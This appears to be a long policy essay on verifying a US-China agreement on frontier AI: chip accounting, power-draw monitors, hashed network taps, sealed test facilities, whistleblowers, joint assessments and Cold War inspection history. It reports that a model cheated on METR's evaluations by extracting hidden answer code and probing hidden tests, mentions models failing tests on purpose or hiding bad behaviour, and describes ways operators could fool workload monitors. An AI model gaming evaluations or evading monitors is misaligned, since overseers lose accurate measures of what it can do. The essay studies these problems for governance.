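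Better methods make the problem worse. According to the proposed agreement, the compute needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. The table applies that rate to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today.

| Years from now | Compute needed | Time for 5,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 579 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 193 days |
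| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 64 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 days |

A fixed limit therefore restricts less every year. The two governments could lower it, but inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips. After three years, even 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP run in about ten weeks. If Epoch AI's estimate of a sixfold gain each year is right, this would happen sooner.

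Progress also comes in jumps. The proposed agreement cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years' progress from one invention. Even if B accounted for every chip it owns, A would still not know whether B's researchers had just found something comparable.

### Measuring power

A meter on the power supply can help show what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained 17 open-weight models, ran them for users (inference), or did work unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished the three with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stands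 out mainly because the chip periodically updates the model's weights, which leaves a recognizable pattern in the current.

The researchers also disguised training as inference in four ways. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, even when it had not seen that kind before. It caught the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, until an extra rule raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, which would hold back even a cheat who escaped detection.

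However, inspectors cannot foresee every disguise. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded what permitted work looks like and had a monitor raise an alarm at anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day's recordings, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

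The weak point is the original recording. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, they will notice, because the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does that work. But an operator who slips training into the recording can cause the monitor to miss hidden training while appearing to work perfectly. Inspectors can test the alarm by running some training themselves, although Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording.

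Power readings are a less reliable measure of how much work the chips did, because the energy a calculation uses varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that a meter alone cannot rule out a great deal of hidden work. Even with every extra restriction they considered, work equal to 5.9 per cent of the machine's capacity could go unnoticed. At full capacity for 90 days, the 100,000 chips in the example could do 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the same percentage applied to them, about 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could go unnoticed, nearly three times the hidden share in the example.

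These are early laboratory results. Both studies of hidden training used an H200 hosted by the same engineering firm, and Kimpson's model was tiny compared with frontier models. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the H200 is the best chip Chinese buyers can get under licence, but orders have fallen as China tries to build its own. Someone would have to repeat the work on Chinese chips before it could support an agreement between the two countries. B might also object to very detailed readings, since attackers have used such signals to recover parts of a model's design.

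Power readings would also do little to ease A's particular worry, because automated researchers are models in use, and their power draw would probably look much like that of chatbots answering customers.

### Keeping records that B cannot alter

A needs records to learn what the chips computed, but B won't want to hand over its data. One way around this is to use a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can recalculate the hash and check whether it matches, but the hash reveals practically nothing about the file's contents.

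Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. The taps hash the data passing through, and the rival receives the hashes while the data centre's operator keeps the data. Later the rival picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to send the matching data to a sealed facility, where machines check it against what the operator declared. If the operator has changed the data since it was hashed, the hashes will not match.

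B also needs to know that the taps are not leaking its data to A. The design therefore splits the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so B can read everything A receives. Neither side has to trust a processor the other built.

A does not need to check every record. If B has falsified a share p of them, then k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

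With 3,200 checks, A has a 96 per cent chance of catching B if one record in a thousand is false, however many records there are. If only one in a million is false, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. By sampling, A should therefore catch a large undeclared programme, whose results fill many records, but could easily miss a single message describing a new training method.

The taps would also pick up only what enters or leaves the building, not the work done inside it. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop B from getting out the results of undeclared work, and say the device would not directly prevent the work itself. The device would not cover a data centre that B had never declared. The researchers have specified it but not built it, and expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

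The sealed facility has to check whether the declared model produced a given answer. Running the model again and comparing the two answers is not enough, because tiny differences in rounding can change what it writes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that allows for these differences. The checker runs the declared model on the same input and scores how well each piece of the original answer fits what that model would produce. Persistently poor scores suggest that B used another model, a version of the declared one that needs less computing power, or different settings.

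In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips themselves should store occasional snapshots of the weights they were training, for inspectors to compare with the developer's records. Several newer designs put the checking equipment outside the chips, so that B can keep its hardware and A does not have to trust it. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, for example, uses taps to collect the evidence and a facility cut off from outside networks to judge it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also drafted the proposed agreement on superintelligence.)

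### Plans and pilots

The main proposals differ in how small a project they are meant to detect. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for 60 days, at the speed assumed earlier, would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the level at which the proposed agreement would ban a training run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites too.

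They also differ on how soon any of this could work. Harack and colleagues think states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could get around the technical measures until researchers have made substantial progress. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims that its plan would be technically sufficient if states carried it out now.

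Much of this disagreement is about how much intrusion B must tolerate. The proposed agreement would initially give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, even though sensitive information might leak. Harack and his co-authors want methods that a government could accept even for its intelligence services and armed forces. Inspectors on site can make up for some of the missing technology, but their presence is also what a laboratory with secrets would like least.

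Engineers have begun to build parts of these systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the firm's work combining network taps with the checks from DiFR on a rack of H200s. According to the same post, a startup called Lucid Computing is running tests on H100 servers with a red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment. A government pays for the red team, which controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

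Both companies want this field to grow, which is a reason to treat their accounts of progress with some caution and to find Lucid's admissions of difficulty especially believable. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the security of the checking servers, the correct installation of taps and the physical security of the site as "not on track". Red-teaming of the system that reruns B's computations has not started. The company hopes to have a complete system in a working data centre, with a competent team paid to break it, within 18 months.

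In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. In November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) set out three approaches that the two countries could combine: oversight, technical proofs and checks built into infrastructure. The group behind the paper, which includes Chinese and Western researchers, says the methods vary in maturity.

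Governments are further behind. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that their planned mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November.

### Testing a model in a sealed facility

Computing records show how B made or used a model, but A has to test the model to find out what it can do. Testing is difficult because A wants to keep its questions secret, so that B cannot prepare the model for them, and B wants to keep the weights secret.

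Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have inspected and can use for private computations. To start a test there, B might give A a hash of the weights, which commits B to one particular model. B then loads the weights onto machines with no outside connection, and A adds its questions. The machines run the test and release only the result. Both sides then watch as the memory is wiped or destroyed.

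If the seal holds, very little information gets out. The results of 1,000 pass-or-fail questions fill 125 bytes at most. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is eight billion times as large, so A could not reconstruct it from the results. But if the model passed a task that A's own researchers had thought impossible, they would learn that it can be done and might start looking for the method.

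A pass is also better evidence than a failure, because a model may fail on purpose or for lack of time or tools. Either way, the test covers only the model B chose to bring.

The record checks could narrow that last gap. Amodo would like it to be provable that the model running on certain chips, such as those a company uses for its own AI research, is a particular model that has passed certain tests. A would check the model in the sealed facility, then use hashes and repeated runs to confirm that the same model was running in B's laboratory. A could then be fairly sure what those chips were running, but it would still have to worry about any chips that B had not declared.

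No such facility exists for American and Chinese frontier models, and the two governments would first have to settle who designs and runs the tests. They also have reason to build one early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to make verification resistant to highly capable AI. If B already had the system A fears, B might use it to find flaws in the taps, the sensors or the test itself.

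### Asking the people who do the work

Counting chips cannot reveal a new idea, so the proposed agreement relies partly on information from people. It would ban research that leads towards superintelligence and check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. By the proposal's estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to keep track of. Inspectors would also look at the methods used in medium-sized training runs, since a method not on the approved list would suggest that someone had done banned research.

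B would dislike that last check more than almost any other, because the inspectors could take an unfamiliar method home in their heads.

Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes the most readily available measures, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they can lie. They suggest that whistleblowers should report privately and on narrow subjects, which would limit what else gets out. An engineer could tell inspectors that an undeclared project exists without explaining how it works.

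The more people know about a hidden project, the more likely it is that someone will report it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only 20 know, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that each person decides independently, which is too optimistic where everyone fears the same security service. Automated research would make reports less likely, because B would need fewer people to carry out a secret project as AI systems took over the work.

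An insider's report can also be wrong. In the rumour case, the engineer had only heard about the self-improving system from a colleague. A protected channel would let inspectors ask who had seen the system, which would be a better first response than sabotage.

### Reporting how far AI is automating research

B could also tell A regularly how much B's AI systems contribute to making better ones. These reports would be especially informative if they included the share of research that AI does, the compute spent on experiments, and how much faster the work goes as a result.

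Anthropic already publishes a version of the first, with a figure of 26 per cent for August 2026. A share like this can mislead because equal increases in it can speed up work by very different amounts. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people take as long as before on the rest, the whole job goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast.

| Share done by AI | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
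| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A rise from 90 to 99 per cent could matter more than all the earlier increases, though it would look small in a report. The formula assumes that the share measures working time, but a developer's figure may measure something else. A laboratory could raise its share by giving AI many trivial tasks, or lower it by having a person sign off on work that AI did. Anthropic's use of its own models as judges adds to the doubt. A would learn more from the trend than from any single figure, if B kept the same definition.

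Compute spent on experiments would be easier for inspectors to check, since they would already be accounting for B's chips. But the figure could rise because B's researchers were running wasteful experiments, or fall because they had learned to get the same answers from smaller ones. B would also have to separate experiments from ordinary training, and AI agents doing research from those serving customers. Inspectors and B could honestly disagree about where to draw these lines, and B could also misclassify work deliberately, which it may have reasons to do.

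A most wants to know how much AI is speeding up B's research, but this is also the hardest thing to measure. B can say that a project took one month instead of four, but the four months are a guess about what would have happened without AI. B could instead report how quickly its methods are becoming more efficient. If the compute needed for a given result normally falls to a third each year and now falls to a ninth, B is making two years' progress in one. Yet a single discovery as good as the transformer could produce nearly the same figure without any automation. If B reported the figure, it would also reveal to every competitor that a large improvement was possible.

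## Joint assessments of frontier AI

A could rely more on B's reports about its own research if someone other than B had checked them. A joint assessment is a judgement of how far frontier AI has advanced, made by a body that rival states all find credible. A could plan around that body's findings instead of the worst case A's analysts could imagine. Rival governments tried something similar for nuclear tests in the summer of 1958, a few months before the failed conference on surprise attack, and it worked for a while.

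### The test-ban experts

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study whether instruments could detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. James Fisk of Bell Laboratories led the Western scientists, who came from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fyodorov led those from the Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania. Within eight weeks they had agreed on a report describing a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships, which would record sound waves and earth tremors and collect radioactive debris. The experts expected that 20 to 100 tremors a year would be as strong as an underground explosion of five kilotons or more and remain unexplained. Inspectors could visit the sites of those tremors.

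The scientists could agree partly because their question was narrow. Their report did not have to settle whether there should be a ban, and nobody had to reveal how a bomb worked. Soviet seismologists could also check American calculations, because an explosion shakes the ground in the same way whoever sets it off. But the scientists settled the size of the network partly by bargaining. The Americans had talked of about 650 stations, enough to identify explosions of one kiloton, and the Soviets of about 110. The British suggested a number in between.

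The agreement was fragile because the experts knew little about underground explosions. Their evidence came mainly from Rainier, a single American test in Nevada in 1957. In autumn 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, and the signals were weaker than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that the network could reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that exploding a bomb inside a huge cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

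Moscow suspected that Washington had found the new data because it wanted to avoid a ban. Some American officials did want to avoid one, but the data were sound. In the summer of 1959, scientists from the two sides agreed on ways to detect tests in space. Scientists met again late that year to review the underground problem, but they could not agree and issued separate statements. The 1963 treaty followed roughly the same division, banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

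There was no procedure for revising the 1958 report, so each correction reopened the negotiation and made the side that brought it look as if it was backing out. A joint body on AI would face this problem constantly. It would need to agree in advance on how new evidence could change its findings, and to publish revisions often enough that nobody read a motive into any one of them.

### What the existing bodies can see

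The governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, including China's, started the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute. About thirty countries and organizations, including China, nominated members of the report's advisory panel, but the writers have the final say over the text. The United States declined to back the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

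The joint assessment draws on published research and whatever companies choose to disclose, not on direct examination of unreleased systems. Experts from rival countries can agree on the 2026 edition's wide range of possible progress to 2030 because it rules out very little. The range is probably an honest summary of the evidence, but A could not use it to judge whether the chance of a breakthrough in B was above 12.5 per cent, the level at which sabotage became attractive in the earlier example.

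The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, over American opposition. Members serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. They must summarize existing research once a year without prescribing policy, and they have no right to inspect a company's unreleased models.

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary agreements with the companies. Both institutes belong to an international network that began work in November 2024. In one early exercise, members gave the same tests to the same model and found that small differences in method could change the scores. Rival governments should expect the same problem that these allies had. China does not belong to the network, and a finding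 by American allies that American AI is harmless would do little to reassure Beijing.

Private evaluators also test models before release, on the developer's terms. METR (2026), an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The company also answered questions about risk and told METR about internal incidents.

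In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its post. METR understood that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR asks readers not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight. OpenAI had required the same review when METR evaluated an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A Chinese official reading a reassuring report of this kind can't know whether an alarming one would have been published.

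Outside evaluators have also complained that they must justify each request for information. This seriously hampers the search for a hidden breakthrough, because evaluators have to know roughly what exists before they can explain why it matters.

Evaluators who worked inside a laboratory every day might avoid this problem. They could notice that a team had stopped talking about its work, or that an internal model was doing jobs that engineers used to do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. METR's experience with Sol supports the idea. METR worries that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour better, and says a traditional test before release cannot rule this out without deep access to a company's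 internal systems.

Embedded evaluators could also help a foreign government, but only if it trusted them. Beijing would have little reason to trust people whom two American companies had chosen and could dismiss, and the companies would be reluctant to embed anyone Beijing had chosen. Evaluators from a third country might be acceptable to both if that country had no frontier laboratory and could resist pressure from either side.

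### Three answers from one set of tests

Even with good access, testers may not reach a single answer. METR usually summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To estimate this, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

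Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in this way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other rules.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
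|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about a year and a half of progress. The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five working years, because leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

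American and Chinese assessors could honestly defend different figures for the same runs of Sol. An American could say that a model that takes the answer from hidden files has not done the work, so 11 hours is right. A Chinese military analyst might reply that getting into those files is the very skill that worries him. A joint body would have to agree on its scoring rules before it saw any results, since afterwards each side would know which rule suited it.

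METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. A joint body might therefore do better to answer a yes-or-no question about a dangerous ability than to publish a score. However, METR based its conclusion about Sol on other test results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those results depend on the developer's honesty. The trend is reasonable evidence about an ordinary model but poor evidence about a sudden breakthrough, which would by definition depart from it.

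### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The two governments held their first dialogue on AI under the new arrangement in September 2026. It took place during the eighth round of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides. Including AI in the trade talks brings it to the attention of powerful people, but they are also bargaining over tariffs, and either side might be tempted to trade a finding about AI for something else.

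After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, each government published its own account, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House announced the incident channel and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese account is almost the same but refers to AI rather than SI throughout, although the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

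Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash would count, and who would answer at each end. Even a well-run channel would carry only one government's account of an incident. A joint assessment made beforehand would give the other government something to compare that account with.

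Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included their agreement on military decisions. The next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

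Officials set the next round of the dialogue for the 27th of the month, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). None of these announcements provided for either country to examine the other's models. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expected would still be a useful start, because governments that test the same way can compare their results later.

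Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Trump feels free to approve such talks because he is confident that the United States is ahead. If Chan is right, a joint finding that China was only weeks behind could weaken that confidence and make Washington less willing to continue, even if the finding was accurate.

OpenAI has proposed a global body on AI that would include China, but a company cannot commit the US and Chinese governments to joining. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". A body that only assessed AI might be easier for him to accept because it would not regulate anything, although the US government opposed the UN panel, which also has no power to regulate.

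### Three possible designs

A joint assessment could take one of three forms. Experts from many countries could publish a summary of what is known, as in the International AI Safety Report. Experts from both rivals could confidentially test unreleased models together in a sealed facility and send a short result to both governments. Or each country could separately assess both sides' AI, and the two could then compare their findings.

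| | Published synthesis | Confidential joint testing | Parallel national assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | Fairly high, if many countries choose the experts | Depends on who appoints and pays the testers | Low, but each government trusts its own team |
| **Access to unreleased systems** | None | Good, for models the owner brings | Good at home, poor abroad |
| **Speed** | Months | Days or weeks, once a facility exists | Weeks |
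| **Main risk of capture** | Governments press for vague wording | The developer controls what the testers see | Officials shade the results |

Anyone can criticize a published synthesis, so it is hard to corrupt outright, but it is too slow for an emergency. The International AI Safety Report issued two shorter updates between its first and second editions because a yearly report could not keep up. If a laboratory could pass the danger point in a month, even the eight weeks the scientists needed in 1958 would be too long.

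Joint testing could be much faster, and it has an encouraging precedent in nuclear arms control. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of testing bombs above an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. Soviet explosions looked larger partly because shock waves travel more efficiently through the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than through the rock under Nevada. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site with their own instruments. Two years later the treaty that set the limit came into force, with a new protocol for checking compliance.

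Those scientists knew that the explosion in front of them was the one they had come to measure. AI testers would lack that assurance, and A would also have to believe that B did not control the testing body. Suppose A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that B has a self-improving system, and that an honest body would find such a system 90 per cent of the time. If the body finds nothing, A's estimate falls to about 9 per cent, which is below the 12.5 per cent at which A would turn to sabotage. But if A also sees a 20 per cent chance that B controls the body, and that it would therefore find nothing whatever the truth, A's estimate falls only to about 22 per cent. The finding would prevent sabotage only if A put the chance that B controls the body below about 5 per cent.

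Parallel assessments avoid this problem because A relies on its own people. They are also the easiest to start, since both countries already do part of the work. The American institute published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published tests covering models from both countries. But such work can lose its value abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the American evaluation as proof that American AI dominates, so a Chinese reader could easily dismiss its technical findings as advertising.

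The global system for detecting nuclear tests now works partly on this principle. An international centre in Vienna collects readings from hundreds of stations and sends them, with a standard analysis, to every member government. Each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Because members do not have to agree on a joint verdict, the system can survive disagreement about a single tremor.

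The two AI powers could begin with an open-weight model, which both can already test in full. If their scores differed, engineers could look for the cause, such as different rules about cheating, before anyone's secrets were involved.

Unreleased models are harder to assess jointly, because A's assessors have no access to B's. B's institute could test each new model before release, record the results and give A a hash of the document. Once the model was released, B would give A the document, and A could use the hash to check that it was unaltered, then run its own tests on the model. After ten or twenty releases, A would know how accurate B's private assessments had been. A could then give some weight to B's assessment of an unreleased model, though B might have reported honestly on ordinary models so that A would believe a false report about one it wanted to hide.

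## Who gains when an open and a closed society both open up

When two countries give each other equal access, the one that was more open to begin with can gain more. During the Cold War, a Soviet officer could learn a good deal about American forces from congressional hearings, newspapers and trade magazines, while an American officer had few such sources on Soviet forces. Suppose each officer wanted to know 100 facts about the other side, and the Soviet officer already knew 80 while the American knew 20. If both countries opened up completely, the American would learn 80 new facts and the Soviet officer only 20. Schelling acknowledged in 1960 that the lack of intelligence was mainly on the American side.

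The CIA's *Intelligence Implications of a Census and Verification of Armed Forces and Armaments*, a top-secret estimate of 1951, examined what the United States and the Soviet Union would each learn if inspectors counted both countries' weapons. The CIA expected the United States to gain more incidental knowledge, such as the state of the economy and the standard of military training, because Soviet society was closed. But it thought detailed inspection of atomic research would help the Soviet Union more. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) uses the estimate as early evidence that governments consider what each side would learn from inspection.

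A government with a smaller force had good reason to hide it, though Americans often took Soviet refusals to open up as a sign of bad intentions. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* found no sign that Moscow was trying to match the United States in the number of its intercontinental weapons. If an attacker who knows where a country's missiles are can destroy 90 per cent of them, a country with 200 missiles would have 20 left for retaliation, but a country with 20 would have two. If the attacker cannot find the missiles, all 20 may survive. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that Moscow's main worry was that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets. This makes Khrushchev's refusal of Open Skies look less unreasonable.

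Secrecy also spared Soviet leaders embarrassment. According to Coe and Vaynman, the head of the General Staff objected at a 1986 Politburo meeting that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later wrote that opposition to inspection had mostly been an effort to hide such failings.

But Schelling suggested that Moscow might prefer Washington to know how weak its missile force was, because if an exaggerated estimate led the Americans to start a crash programme, the Soviet Union would have to spend money to match it, and war might become more likely. To reveal the truth, the Soviets would have had to give up the benefits of bluffing and find a way to prove how many missiles they had without giving away targets.

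Neither government took a consistent position on inspection. Moscow accepted it in Antarctica in 1959, where it had no military secrets to protect. Washington sometimes proposed inspections that it would have considered unsafe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and look bad.

### Enough proof without too much exposure

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even when both could save money, because inspections that can prove a state is not cheating may also reveal how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but they consider this incomplete because a state could always let inspectors go anywhere. For states A and B to reach an agreement, A must be able to detect B's cheating well enough to deter it, without learning so much that A would rather attack or build up its own forces.

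Illustrative numbers show how these two requirements can conflict. Two states divide 100. If they fight, A gets 50, B gets 40 and the other 10 is lost. B can try to arm in secret at a cost of 1, with a 10 per cent chance of success, and could then demand 90. The attempt is worth 0.1 × (90 − 40) − 1 = 4 to B. To keep B honest, A can offer at most the 10 that fighting would waste. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then finds out, or if A detects an attempt that has failed. If d is the chance of such detection, B stays honest when

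10 × (0.1 + 0.9d) ≥ 4

A therefore has to detect at least one in three failed attempts. If its satellites and spies can do that, the two states can make an agreement without inspectors.

Otherwise B has to let inspectors in, and what they learn improves A's prospects in a fight. Suppose that every 10 percentage points of detection shift 1 from B's payoff in a fight to A's. The chance of detection A needs then rises to 38 per cent, since new weapons are worth more to a state that is more exposed. The chance also cannot exceed 60 per cent. B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 44 to it, so an agreement can leave A with no more than 56, and above 60 per cent A would get more than that by attacking. An agreement is therefore possible if the chance of detection is between 38 and 60 per cent. But if every 10 points of detection shift 2 instead of 1, A needs at least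 43 per cent and B can safely allow only 30, so no agreement is possible.

If inspection revealed nothing except whether B was arming, the two could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could keep widening the inspectors' access without exposing its other forces. In the model, B also has a reason to stay closed even if everyone already knows that it is arming, since secrecy protects the rest of its forces. A state's refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence that it is hiding what they are looking for.

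Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking example. It had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam did plan to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but much of the danger that inspectors posed to him came from the American effort to overthrow him, which the United States could have abandoned.

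Democracies have resisted inspection for similar reasons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without using inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and spies could easily see it in the shipyard. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspection, which Britain opposed. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low British stocks of war material had fallen. France would then have realized that Britain could do little to keep its promise of protection against Germany.

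The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how careful design can limit what inspections reveal. The Americans first demanded the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time, then realized that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to visit factories making stealth aircraft. The final treaty gave each side continuous monitoring of only one missile factory, and a sensor at the Soviet plant distinguished banned missiles from permitted ones. In 2015 Iran likewise accepted close monitoring of its reactors and enrichment plants, but not of the military bases where it had reportedly tested explosives.

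The evidence for the theory is weakened because Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it. A government that wants an agreement for other reasons will find the risks easier to accept. The Soviet reassessment came under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose political allies overruled the generals. Vaynman has since given domestic politics more weight. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), a summary of her later book, describes how leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

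### Applying the trade-off to AI

Vaynman and Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control because monitoring would expose military and economic secrets. An inspector at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards for military AI, such as distinctive hardware, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian AI. This would do little about the rumour that worries A, because a company's self-improving system would carry no military marking. They also assume that breakthroughs will be fairly visible, since companies profit from publicizing them, but OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026, which weakens that assumption.

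The trade-off is less severe for some kinds of AI inspection than for others. Counting chips or running a sealed test reveals much less than letting inspectors question researchers about their current experiments. Coe and Vaynman's theory therefore suggests that the United States and China could most easily reach an agreement about large data centres, which, like the battleships of the 1920s, are slow to build and hard to hide. Such an agreement would not cover new algorithms.

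### How visible the United States and China are

Coe and Vaynman expect inspection to be safer for a country with a free press and civilian-owned sites than for one where the military owns the sites and the government controls the news. The United States looks like the first kind and China like the second, but the comparison is less straightforward for AI. The last column is a rough judgement of which country an outsider can see into more easily.

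| | United States | China | Easier to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published research** | Leading companies withhold many training methods | DeepSeek and others publish detailed methods | China |
| **Open weights** | Some good models, but the best are closed | Many of the leading models | China |
| **Corporate disclosure laws** | Listed companies report spending; California requires published safety plans | Listed companies report spending; safety filings go to regulators | United States |
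| **Press and courts** | Free press; lawsuits bring out internal documents | Censored press; courts under Communist Party control | United States |
| **Staff who speak out** | Common, with some legal protection | Rare and risky | United States |
| **Chip supply** | Mostly from suppliers with public accounts | Imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented computing abroad | United States |
| **Military programmes** | Published budgets and many contracts, but secret details | Some purchase notices, but few details of spending | United States |
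| **Foreign intelligence access** | Large companies with international staff | Laboratories that are probably harder to infiltrate | United States |

The United States is easier to observe in six of the eight rows, but the other two cover the technology itself. In the Cold War, foreigners could read about American weapons but had to guess about Soviet ones. Today, an American researcher can download a leading Chinese model and examine its inner workings, but a Chinese researcher can only send questions to a leading American one, if the company allows it. The Wire China reports that 41 per cent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face come from Chinese companies, although China blocks the site.

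The Chinese state is less open than its companies. Beijing publishes broad goals for AI but much less about how many chips each laboratory will get. In the United States, companies building large data centres usually need local permits, and Microsoft and Google have to tell shareholders roughly how much they are spending.

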